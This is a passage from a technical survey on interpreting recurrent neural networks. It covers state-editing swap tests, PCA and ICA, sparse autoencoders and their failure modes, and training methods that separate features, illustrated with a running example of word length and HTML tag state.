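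The network may also undo an edit. If a researcher changes only an LSTM's hidden state, the old value can return from the cell state at the next character. Giulianelli and colleagues edited both the hidden state and the cell state, and found that the improvement in the probes' accuracy lasted through the rest of the sentence and in some cases grew. The improvement also appeared in the gates, which they had not edited directly. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly because these have only one state to edit.

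In the running example, predictions for later characters also help to distinguish the intended effect from a side effect. Changing the tag state should affect predictions until the next closing bracket, even across spaces, while an accidental change to the word-length count should disappear at the next space, when the counter resets. Both changes might alter the prediction for the next character, so measuring that prediction alone could not separate them.

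### A swap test for the running pair

A direct test would swap only the tag component between two texts, then check that the chance of a closing bracket changes while predictions that depend on word length stay the same. The result would be hard to judge in ordinary HTML because long web addresses inside tags contain no spaces, so a network that correctly detects that the text is inside a tag may treat length differently.

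A researcher can avoid the problem by training the network on artificial markup in which words have the same distribution of lengths inside and outside tags. Outside tags, every word ends with a space. Inside tags, half end with a space and half with a closing bracket. The total chance that a word ends at the next character then depends only on its length so far, and the share of that chance that goes to the closing bracket depends only on whether the word is inside a tag.

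The researcher estimates v and the isolating readout r for tag state by joint regression on one part of the text, fitting them separately at each distance from the opening bracket. For an LSTM, the vector should include both the hidden state and the cell state. On new pairs of texts, the edit is

h′ = h_base + v (r · (h_source − h_base))

Take the earlier pair, with a three-letter word outside a tag as the base and a six-letter word inside a tag as the source. Suppose the chance that a word ends is 20% after three letters and 50% after six, and rises evenly in between. The possible outcomes in this made-up example are:

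| Outcome | Space | Closing bracket | Word ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap, or the edit has no effect | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Only the tag state changes | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| The tag state also adds 0.8 letters | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| The source's word length comes across too | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The researcher should report the change in the closing bracket's share separately from the change in the total chance of a word ending. Averaging the two into one score, as RAVEL does, would give half the maximum score to an edit that has no effect.

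A few controls guard against other explanations. Swapping the component between two texts that are both outside tags, but have words of different lengths, should change nothing. A random edit of the same size should have much less effect on the probability of a closing bracket. The reverse swap, which puts the component from a text outside a tag into a text inside one, should remove the bracket from the predictions. The researcher then continues with the base text and checks that closing brackets remain likely after the next space, that the chance of a word ending still follows the new word's length, and that both predictions return to normal after a closing bracket.

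Single swaps become unreliable at very high overlap. With a cosine of 0.99 and a noise level of 0.3, the measured difference in tag state between two texts has a standard deviation of 3, although the true difference is only 1. Averaging that difference over many pairs of texts before adding it along v reduces the noise.

If the total chance of a word ending rises to 28%, a second edit, adding (0, 0.6) instead of v, can help explain why. If the network reads length along u, this edit brings the total back to 20%. If it uses the isolating readout, adding v already keeps the total at 20%, and adding (0, 0.6) lowers it. Comparing the two edits shows whether the network's own weights correct for the overlap.

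## Finding separate features without labels

Joint regression and the swap tests need a label for every feature that matters. Unsupervised methods use only the hidden states, so they have to rely on assumptions about how features behave instead of labels. Word length and tag state violate the usual assumptions.

### Principal and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) always finds orthogonal components, so it cannot return two encoding directions with a cosine of 0.8. If word length and tag state are uncorrelated and rescaled to a variance of 1, the first component points along u + v and the second along u − v, so the first measures the sum of the two features and the second measures their difference. With the earlier variances of 4 for word length and 0.25 for tag state, the first component is within 2 degrees of u, but the second is 55 degrees away from v.

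Even without the requirement of orthogonality, PCA could not determine the feature directions, because it uses only the covariance matrix, and different pairs of directions can produce the same matrix. For example, two uncorrelated features of variance 1 along u and v give the same covariance as two along (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses statistics beyond the covariance. It assumes that the hidden state is a linear mixture of statistically independent features, that at most one of them is normally distributed, and, in its standard form, that there are no more features than dimensions. ICA first rescales the states to have the same variance in every direction, which makes the directions of uncorrelated features orthogonal, and then searches for the rotation that makes the outputs as independent as possible. If the assumptions hold and there is little noise,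 it recovers both the encoding directions and the isolating readouts, up to order, sign and scale, even when the directions overlap strongly.

Word length and tag state are unlikely to be independent, but the rescaling step forces the outputs to be uncorrelated. If two features of variance 1 have a correlation of 0.5 and one output matches the first feature exactly, the other output must be proportional to the second feature minus half the first.

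### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at a time. It computes a list of activities a from the hidden state h and uses them to rebuild the state:

a = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = c + Σ a_i d_i

Each d_i is a dictionary entry, a direction of length 1. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions, so it can in principle represent features in superposition. Training minimizes the average of

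|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ a_i

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes total activity. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest activities for each input instead of penalizing total activity.

The entry d_i estimates an encoding direction, and the matching row of E serves as a readout direction. The two can differ because training fits them separately. For the running pair, the entries u and v with the isolating readouts (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) would rebuild every hidden state exactly.

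The penalty favours the true directions when features are usually active one at a time. The table gives an example with two features that are each either 0 or 1 and have encoding directions u and v. It shows the total activity that each of three dictionaries needs to rebuild the hidden state exactly, with c set to zero.

| Dictionary entries | Only the first feature active | Only the second active | Both active |
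|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| u and v | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| u, v and the direction halfway between them | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

The total activity is at least the length of the vector it rebuilds, and equals that length only when every active entry points in the same direction as the vector. So when an input has one active feature, no dictionary can rebuild it with less total activity than the dictionary of u and v.

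The halfway entry saves 0.1 when both features are active. If the features are rare and independent, they seldom occur together, and the autoencoder gains almost nothing from the extra entry. But if they nearly always occur together, the halfway entry is the most useful of the three, and a small dictionary may contain only that entry for them. Besides saving activity, sparsity therefore helps the autoencoder distinguish u from v, because this requires inputs with only one active feature.

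Word length and tag state are both active at every letter of a tag name, so a wide dictionary might have a single entry for "third letter of a word inside a tag", pointing along 3u + v. Using this entry in place of the two separate ones would reduce the total activity needed to rebuild the state from 4 to 3.85. Shi and colleagues describe work by Leask and colleagues that found signs of such combined entries in a language model. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those entries, using about four of its own 2,304 entries to represent each one.

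### Splitting a count into ranges

Word length breaks the sparsity assumption because it is above zero at every letter. Suppose lengths from 0 to 6 are equally common and lie on a line along u. One entry can represent them all, with an average activity of 3. If the constant c includes 3u, the autoencoder only has to add or subtract the difference from 3, which lowers the average activity to 1.7. Activities cannot be negative, so this takes two entries, one along u for lengths above 3 and one along −u for lengths below 3. A researcher browsing the dictionary would find a "long word" entry and a "short word" entry, and might not realise that the network stores a single count.

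If the count lies on a curve, an autoencoder may divide it into more ranges. Shi and colleagues report that dictionary entries split up the curved character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Bhalla and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B with five autoencoder designs. The explained variance of curved features kept rising as they allowed more entries, even when the entries far outnumbered the dimensions those features occupied. When the feature was the calendar year, most dictionaries had some entries that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade.

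An autoencoder can also split a feature that has no finer structure. Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters, so the data had only two true features. A random dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two entries, for penalty weights λ up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, they found a yes-or-no feature spread over at least ten entries, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. An autoencoder might likewise split tag state into several entries that each cover some tags, which would not show that the network distinguishes those kinds of tag.

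### Absorption and hedging

Absorption occurs when one feature is active only if another is. For example, a character inside a quoted web address, as in `<a href="map.html">`, is also inside a tag. An autoencoder could activate both a tag entry and an address entry at every character of the address. With absorption, it could instead include the tag direction in the address entry and leave the tag entry inactive there.

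Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which separate entries and absorption both rebuild the hidden state perfectly. The two features have orthogonal directions w₁ and w₂ and a value of 1 when active. If 30% of characters are inside a tag but outside an address, and 20% are inside an address, two separate entries have an average total activity of 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. With absorption, the tag entry reads along w₁ − w₂, so its activity is 0 inside an address, where a single entry along w₁ + w₂ rebuilds the state. The average total activity falls to 0.5, or to 0.58 if every entry must have length 1. The characters that activate the tag entry most would still all be inside tags, so examining them would not reveal that the entry is inactive inside addresses.

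In the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that detected words beginning with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but did not activate on "short", where a separate entry for that word signalled the first letter instead. Removing this separate entry lowered the score for the correct first letter, relative to the average incorrect one, by more than 6, whereas removing any other entry changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. The exact rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

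A dictionary that is too small has the opposite problem, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. Training merges correlated features into one entry because this reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has one entry, and the second of two features is active on half of the inputs where the first is active. If their directions w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and have length 1, an entry along w₁ leaves an average squared error of 0.5 on those inputs where the first feature is active. The best single entry points along w₁ + 0.62w₂ and reduces this error to 0.19. For the running pair, a tag entry in a small dictionary might include some of the typical word length inside tags.

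A larger dictionary reduces hedging but encourages splitting and absorption. A merged entry can be correct, because the network itself may store two correlated features along a single direction, as Shi and colleagues point out.

### WriteSAE and matrix-valued states

Most work with sparse autoencoders, including most work on recurrent models, decomposes a layer's output rather than its recurrent state. The output contains what the layer reads from its state at the current token, but the state also holds information that the layer may not read until much later. An autoencoder trained on outputs could therefore miss a stored tag state that has no effect on the current prediction.

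Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trains autoencoders on the recurrent state itself. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model in which some layers are a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. Each head in such a layer keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers as its state. At each token, it partly erases what it has stored along a key vector, scales the remainder by a forget gate and adds a write:

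write = strength × key × valueᵀ

The product of the key and value vectors is a rank-1 matrix, in which the number in row i and column j is the i-th number of the key times the j-th number of the value. WriteSAE limits its dictionary entries to rank 1 too, so each has the same form as a write and takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 16,384. Its training data are the accumulated states from 5,000 passages of web text, not the individual writes.

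Young tests an entry at a token where it is the most active, replacing the model's own write with the entry scaled by its activity and letting the model continue. For comparison, Young either deletes the write or replaces it with a random entry at the same activity. The table shows the median change in the model's final predictions for one head in each of three layers, measured as KL divergence (0 means no change).

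| Layer | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry | Learned entry better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned entry was better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 tested positions. But deletion is an easy baseline to beat, and in layers 1 and 17 the median change with the learned entry was still about 70% of the change from deleting the write.

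The result also does not depend much on the rank-1 design. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state of the layer-9 head and reduced its entries to rank 1 afterwards. The reduced entries beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, against 91.3% for WriteSAE. The matching form did help in Mamba-2-370M, whose writes have a different structure. WriteSAE scored 82.9% there, against 76.3% for the ordinary autoencoder. In RWKV-7, both methods were near chance.

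Better reconstruction did not guarantee better replacements. The autoencoder for a head in the larger Qwen3.5-4B had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the 0.8B model, but its entries beat deletion only 48% of the time. Young concludes that rebuilding the state and matching individual writes are different goals. In a separate test on Mamba-2, entries beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. However, an entry's success had almost no correlation (0.008) with how closely it matched the model's own writes, so it is hard to attribute that success to recovering the model's write directions.

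Young also compared PCA with the dictionary on three selected entries. The leading principal component of the writes had cosines of −0.22, −0.05 and −0.08 with the model's write direction, while the entries matched one of the two vectors in the write with cosines between 0.88 and 0.99. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so only the magnitudes of the PCA cosines matter, and these are small. Three hand-picked examples cannot establish how often PCA fails, but they are consistent with the argument from covariance.

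Of these entries, the one most similar to a markup feature was active at delimiters next to list numbers. But a successful replacement does not show that an entry represents a single feature. For example, a write at the "m" of "em" could carry both the word length and the tag state, and an entry that combined them in the right proportions would replace it perfectly.

### Comparing Mamba with Pythia

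In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) asked whether a recurrent model learns different features from a transformer. They compared the state-space model Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They used autoencoders to decompose the residual stream (the vector to which each layer adds its output) halfway through each model, but did not decompose Mamba's recurrent state. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about what that state holds.

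Nagaraj and colleagues matched each Mamba entry to the Pythia entry with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both entries divided by the number that activate at least one. They counted a pair as aligned if its similarity was above 0.35, which was true for 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba entries (99.98%). They read this as preliminary support for the idea that models trained on similar text learn similar features.

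I think the 99.98% figure isn't very informative, because the best matches had similarities of only 0.234 to 0.411 and Nagaraj and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing this range. If two entries are active equally often and have a similarity of 0.41, each is active without the other on about 42% of its tokens. At a similarity of 0.35, this rises to 48%.

Nagaraj and colleagues also give no chance level for the similarity. Two unrelated entries would have a similarity of about 0.005 if each were active on 1% of tokens, but 0.35 if each were active on 52%. The paper counts an entry as active whenever its activity is above zero and does not report how often that happens. Comparing each Mamba entry with Pythia activities shifted along the text, as in the earlier procedure for cosines, would provide the chance level.

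The dictionaries also differ in size, as Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the Mamba dictionary themselves, with 12,288 entries, and used an existing Pythia dictionary with 32,768. Having more Pythia entries means more candidates for each match, which may inflate the similarities. The Mamba dictionary may also merge features that a larger one would separate.

This second problem affects their most interesting example. One Mamba entry responded to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a timestamp. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting features. They argue that the mixture looks too orderly to come from a small dictionary, but they present their explanation as a hypothesis. It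 rests on one pair of entries, and hedging would produce a similar result. Training dictionaries of equal size on both models would be a fairer test, and training one on Mamba's recurrent state would test the proposed cause more directly.

### Chunks of activity

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) look for recurring patterns of activity instead of directions. They define a chunk as a region around an average activity pattern in some subset of the neurons. For small recurrent networks, their method groups each neuron's values into clusters and writes the hidden state as a string of cluster numbers. It then repeatedly merges strings that often follow each other, much as text compression does, to build a dictionary of common sequences of states.

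Wu and colleagues tested this on simple recurrent networks that predicted the next letter of artificial sequences, such as "ABCD" among repeated Es. A lookup table that mapped the strings to the input letters made no errors on new data. When they replaced the hidden state with the one that normally follows A, B or C and gave the network the pattern's next letter as input, its prediction changed accordingly.

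Overlapping directions would not prevent this method from working for the running pair, as long as noise did not blur neighbouring states together. However, it would assign the third letter of a word to one chunk inside a tag and to another outside it. Word lengths from 0 to 20 would need 42 chunks, and a third yes-or-no feature would double the number. A researcher would still have to label the chunks and compare their averages to find out whether the same change in word length moves the state in the same way inside and outside a tag.

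The method has been tested without labels on recurrent networks only in small experiments. Wu and colleagues also applied chunks to RWKV and Mamba, but they averaged the activity over known occurrences of each word. They tried a different unsupervised method, meant for large models, only on the transformer LLaMA-3.

### Random networks and random seeds

Readable dictionary entries are weak evidence about what a network has learned if an untrained network gives equally readable ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 entries and then used each description to judge where the entry was active. In many settings, the descriptions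 worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. When each occurrence of a token had a new random vector as its input, the judgments were only about as accurate as chance.

A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder trained on it can have entries that respond to one token and are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while entries from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. An autoencoder for an untrained character-level network could have an entry for "<" that looks like a tag feature. An entry from a trained network is evidence of a learned tag state only if it stays active until the closing bracket, and for longer than a similar entry from an untrained network of the same design.

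Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries on chess models, using the board position as the correct answers. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1 for how well single entries detected facts about the board, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries from a random network. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed much of what the network stored about the board.

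Learning the dictionary directions may add little to a score, even when the network itself is trained. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well feature descriptions predicted activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On causal edits from the RAVEL benchmark, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

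Another check is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start. In Young's experiments, the number of entries of each type varied by only 4% to 12% between runs, but fewer than 1% of individual entries had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of entries had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These results are hard to compare because both the thresholds and the models differ.

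Dictionary entries that differ between runs can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries had weak individual effects but lay mostly in subspaces that reappeared between runs. For example, if word length occupies a plane, two runs may represent it with different entries. A researcher should then use principal angles to compare the planes that the two sets of entries span.

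### What a dictionary entry can establish

A dictionary entry is a direction that helped to rebuild the hidden states from a few active entries. If its activity predicts tag state on text with the same word lengths inside and outside tags, the hidden state contains information about tags beyond word length. Even then, the entry may not point along the encoding direction v, because it may include part of another feature or miss some tags.

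A dictionary can explain much of the variance in the data without finding the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries. Two designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same kind of data, so the failure depends on the design. In a real network, nobody knows the true directions, so researchers cannot tell from the reconstruction error alone whether a dictionary has found them.

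An entry can have the right direction and still be inactive when its feature is present. In a toy experiment by Bal, 22 features had an entry with a cosine above 0.90. Two of those entries were never active when their feature was, and in a deliberately degraded dictionary the number rose to as many as 17. Changing an entry's activity in a network's hidden state can show whether its direction affects the output, but not whether the direction represents only one feature. The lack of a tag entry does not show that the network ignores tags, because the autoencoder may have split the feature or absorbed it into other entries.

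Because word length and tag state have labels, a researcher can check the autoencoder's results directly. After training it without labels, the researcher can estimate u and v by joint regression on separate text and see whether any entries match them. If none do, the researcher can then test whether a small group of entries spans the same directions, and list the word lengths and kinds of tag at which each entry is active. An entry that is active only for long words, or only outside web addresses, would be evidence of splitting or absorption that might not be visible in its strongest examples.

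## Training recurrent networks that keep features apart

Researchers can also try to prevent entanglement during training. If each feature gets its own neurons, the encoding directions are also orthogonal. A weaker result is orthogonal directions that share neurons, like the rotated pair in the earlier example. Some methods improve only the network's outputs or a training score and may leave the hidden state as mixed as before. Few of the experiments use recurrent language models, and none measures word length and tag state.

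### Words that share the credit

Neighbouring words often predict the same thing. In "the black dog jumps", both "black" and "dog" may help predict "jumps". In *Scaffolded input promotes atomic organization in the recurrent neural network language model*, Huebner and Willits (2021) argue that a recurrent network then treats the two words as a unit and spreads the information across both.

The order of training examples can affect whether a network learns two related features or only one. As a made-up example, suppose the score for "jumps" is a + b, where a comes from "dog" and b from "black", and the score should be 1. If the words always occur together and both values start at 0, training changes a and b equally, so each ends at 0.5. If the network first sees "dog" with unrelated adjectives, a alone reaches 1. When "black" later becomes informative, no error is left, so b stays at 0.

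To test the idea, Huebner and Willits made an artificial language of 100,000 four-word sentences of the form A X B Y, with 32 possible words in each position. The X-words fell into four categories, and each X-word's category determined the category of the Y-word. Depending on the condition, the B-word between them also revealed the category in all, half or none of the sentences. Simple recurrent networks with 64 units learned to predict the next word.

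Huebner and Willits compared words by their input weights rather than by directions in the hidden state. They computed the cosine between the input weights (columns of the matrix U) for every pair of words, and counted a pair as belonging to the same category if the cosine was above a threshold. The score is the average of the accuracies for same-category and different-category pairs, at the best threshold, so chance is 0.5. Good separation means a high score for X-words and a low one for B-words.

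When B-words carried no information about the category, X-words scored 1 and B-words stayed at chance. When B-words always identified the category, X-words levelled off near 0.8 and B-words near 0.96, although the X-word alone was still a perfect cue. LSTMs gave similar results. In a variant where the redundant word came before the X-word, the hidden state after both words separated the categories perfectly. The network still represented the category, although neither word's weights fully contained it.

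The remedy was to train networks for 1,500 steps on less redundant sentences, then for 1,500 on fully redundant ones. X-words finished at 0.88 when the first phase had no redundancy, 0.84 when it had some and 0.78 when it was fully redundant. B-words never picked up the category when the first phase had no redundancy.

The results for natural language are weaker. Huebner and Willits used about 5 million words of speech to children and 720 nouns in 30 categories. In one test, they first trained the network on nouns paired with nonsense words that revealed each noun's category, then on the speech. The advantage lasted for millions of steps, but the first phase had already given the network the categories. In a fairer test, they trained a network on the speech, reset all its weights except those of the nouns, and continued training. The paper reports an improvement, but its printed average is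 lower after the reset (65.7%) than without it (66.3%). Neither test significantly changed how well the networks predicted the next word.

For the two features in the running example, the equivalent would be to train first on text with the same word lengths inside and outside tags, and then on ordinary HTML. Nobody appears to have tried this. The result could not be measured from the input weights, because both features depend on earlier characters as well as the current one.

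### Balancing the text

The joint-range theory of Dorrell and colleagues concerns which combinations the data contain, and it predicts separate neurons. To meet its conditions, a researcher would train a ReLU network on

prediction error + α × average |h|² + β × sum of squared weights

As in the earlier calculation, mixed neurons then use more energy than separate ones if the features' extreme values occur in every combination. In the exact theory, this result does not depend on how heavily training penalizes weights relative to activity.

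If the markup consists mostly of long web addresses, the researcher should add long words outside tags and short words inside them. For uncorrelated features, the longest strings inside and outside tags can differ in length, as long as both are at least as far above the average as the minimum is below it. For example, if the average word length is 5 and the minimum is 0, lengths up to 10 have to occur both inside and outside tags.

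Word length always meets this condition if its average is the same inside and outside tags, because a counter passes through every shorter length before reaching its maximum, which is therefore at least twice its average. The researcher only has to match the averages, although a real network might ignore long words that are very rare. Training on such unusual text may make the network's predictions worse on ordinary web pages. Further training on ordinary pages could correct this but might bring back the mixing.

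Another option is to train the network on more tasks. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), recurrent networks developed separate representations of the underlying quantities when they learned enough tasks to cover all of them, even when the inputs were correlated. In the running example, the network could also learn to report whether various combinations of word length and tag state exceed a threshold. This method aims to give the features separate directions, but individual neurons may still respond to both.

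### Penalizing what groups of neurons share

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) divided a recurrent network's neurons into groups and penalized the mutual information between them, which a second neural network estimated during training. In one task, the network had to remember two bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. In another, a GRU had to separate two mixed chaotic signals. The groups specialized while the networks continued to perform well, and the specialization appeared in the groups' activity before it was clear in the weights.

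The two bits resemble two tag switches, but word length and tag state are usually correlated. If one group stores word length exactly and another stores tag state exactly, the groups share at least as much information as the features do. A strong penalty could therefore make the network store one feature less accurately. Using the same distribution of word lengths inside and outside tags would avoid this conflict.

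Other penalties act on a small set of internal variables. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) obtained simple models of behaviour by penalizing a network for carrying excess information from step to step. *A Disentangled Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Neural Connectivity and Dynamics* (2025) penalizes partial correlations between groups of latent dimensions. Each latent dimension can involve many neurons, so this penalty applies to directions rather than single neurons. The experiments used synthetic data and recordings from monkeys and mice, so they do not show whether the method would work for text.

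### Dividing the state in advance

Some architectures divide the hidden state before training starts. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) divides it among several modules with separate weights. At each step, an attention mechanism selects the few modules most relevant to the input. Only these update their states, and a second attention mechanism lets them exchange information. Goyal and colleagues reported that the modules specialized and that the network generalized better when some conditions changed after training.

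For the running pair, one module could update at every letter and another only at angle brackets. The architecture allows this division but does not guarantee it. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) tested modular networks on tasks with known rules and found that they often specialized less well than they could have. Better specialization helped mainly when there were many rules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) likewise found that separate modules do not in general guarantee separate functions. In its toy networks, specialization required meaningfully separable features in the environment and was more likely when resources were limited.

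Sending different inputs to different modules is a stricter approach. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) does this for two tasks. Its modules have no recurrent connections between them, but a shared readout still links them during training. Dividing the inputs this way would not work directly for word length and tag state, because an angle bracket changes both.

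The ordered-neuron LSTM, introduced in *Ordered Neurons* (2018), divides the state by how long it keeps information. Its neurons have a fixed order, and erasing one neuron also erases those before it. The network sets its forget gates by computing weights that add up to 1 and taking their running total. For example, weights of 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give forget gates of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.

This order suits the running example of word length and tag state. A space could clear word length from the early neurons and leave tag state in the later ones, while a closing bracket could clear both. The order would suit tag state and line length less well, because each sometimes has to reset while the other is kept. A line can end inside a tag, and a tag can end in the middle of a line.

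The original evidence came from parsing, where researchers used the gates to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (2019) then showed that an ordinary LSTM's gates gave similar results. The best ordered layer had an F1 score of 47.7 on one standard test set and 65.1 on another, compared with 47.0 and 60.1 for the ordinary LSTM. Good parsing scores therefore do not show that the fixed order separated features.

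### Penalizing the cosine

If a researcher already has labels for two features, the most direct method is to penalize the cosine between their directions, but this can change the researcher's estimates without changing the network. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) fits directions to labelled concepts in a trained network and penalizes any cosine between them. The fitted directions may become orthogonal even if the network's true directions still have a cosine of 0.8. According to the paper, too strong a penalty would probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer match the concepts.

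In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the dot products between its 65,536 dictionary entries. They then fixed the dictionary and inserted the autoencoder halfway through the transformer Gemma 2 2B, so that all information passing that point had to go through it. Finally, they trained the model to work with the autoencoder. With stronger penalties, the entries became closer to orthogonal, and accuracy on a test of school mathematics did not fall significantly. They also report that replacing one first name's entry with another's had fewer side effects.

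Their theory assumes that the model reads each feature along its encoding direction. Orthogonality also helps if the model uses isolating readouts. The two kinds of readout coincide when features are orthogonal, so a researcher can edit one feature without knowing which kind the network uses.

For a recurrent network, a researcher could estimate u and v by joint regression during training and add λ times their squared cosine similarity to the loss. Because the recurrence can change the angle between u and v, the penalty would have to apply at several distances from the opening bracket. Nobody appears to have tested this penalty on a recurrent language model.

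Several methods with similar names address a different problem. For example, the orthogonal LSTM in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) makes each hidden state orthogonal to the sum of the earlier ones, which separates time steps rather than features. This could weaken the tag signal in the hidden state, because a signal that stays on for many characters adds to that sum at every step. The cell state might still preserve the signal.

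### Networks small enough to draw

Researchers have long tried to turn recurrent networks into diagrams. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) grouped hidden states and modelled the network as a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Another approach removes most of the network's connections. Training penalizes nonzero weights, and the researcher then deletes those close to zero and checks that the network still works. The remaining connections may be few enough to draw as a graph.

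Liu and colleagues proposed brain-inspired modular training, which also gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the method's aim as producing modules that people can see directly. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies the method to recurrent networks.

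A readable graph can still have mixed neurons. For example, a network needs only two units to repeat the output "off, off, on". At each step, the first unit turns on if both units had the same value at the previous step, and the second takes the opposite of the first unit's previous value.

| Place in the cycle | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | off | off |
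| 3 | on | on | on |

The output copies the second unit. The rules are easy to follow, but the network needs both units to track its position in the cycle. Sparse connections therefore make the computation easier to trace, but they don't guarantee that each neuron represents only one feature.

The best evidence that such graphs are useful for language models comes from transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers spent about a day explaining each circuit. One circuit counted open brackets by averaging over the text, so its signal weakened as the text grew longer. The researchers used this to write inputs that the model got wrong, and the same attack worked on similarly capable dense models. No comparable study of a sparse recurrent network trained on natural text seems to exist.

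### Accuracy, labels and hidden codes

The experiments give little evidence that separating features has to reduce accuracy. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* that a modular recurrent network learned a memory task faster and generalized better than an equivalent ordinary one. But *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from restricting recurrent connections to modules. Most of the tasks in these experiments are much simpler than predicting text.

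A network with fewer dimensions than features cannot make all the feature directions orthogonal. For example, if two neurons store three features and a penalty makes the first two directions orthogonal, the third must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.71 with one of them. The penalty has then moved the overlap to a feature that the researcher may not be measuring.

Many of these methods also require labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains one part of a language model to represent labelled concepts and another to represent whatever remains. A penalty pushes the covariance between the two parts towards zero. The model is not recurrent, but the same design could separate word length and tag state from everything else in a recurrent network's hidden state if the researcher named both features before training.

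Two values can have zero covariance and still be dependent. If word lengths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, a neuron that is active only at length 2 has zero covariance with word length, even though length completely determines its activity. The second part of the model could therefore keep such a neuron without penalty. A penalty on the cosine has a similar weakness, because the network could store word length along a curve, as in the half-circle example, or use a magnitude code.

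A recurrent encoder trained to hide an attribute from one classifier can learn to defeat that classifier without removing the information. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) trained recurrent text encoders to prevent another network, the adversary, from predicting attributes such as the writer's race or gender. A new classifier trained afterwards could still recover this information. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) reports the same problem for sentiment, even when the new classifier had the same design as the adversary.

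The final test should use measurements that played no part in training. For the running example of tag state and word length, a researcher could train several networks with and without each method, compare their prediction error on ordinary HTML, and then apply new probes, joint regression and the swap test. If a method lowers the cosine between the two fitted directions, but swapping the tag state still changes predictions that depend on word length, the method has separated the directions but not the features' effects on the network's behaviour.
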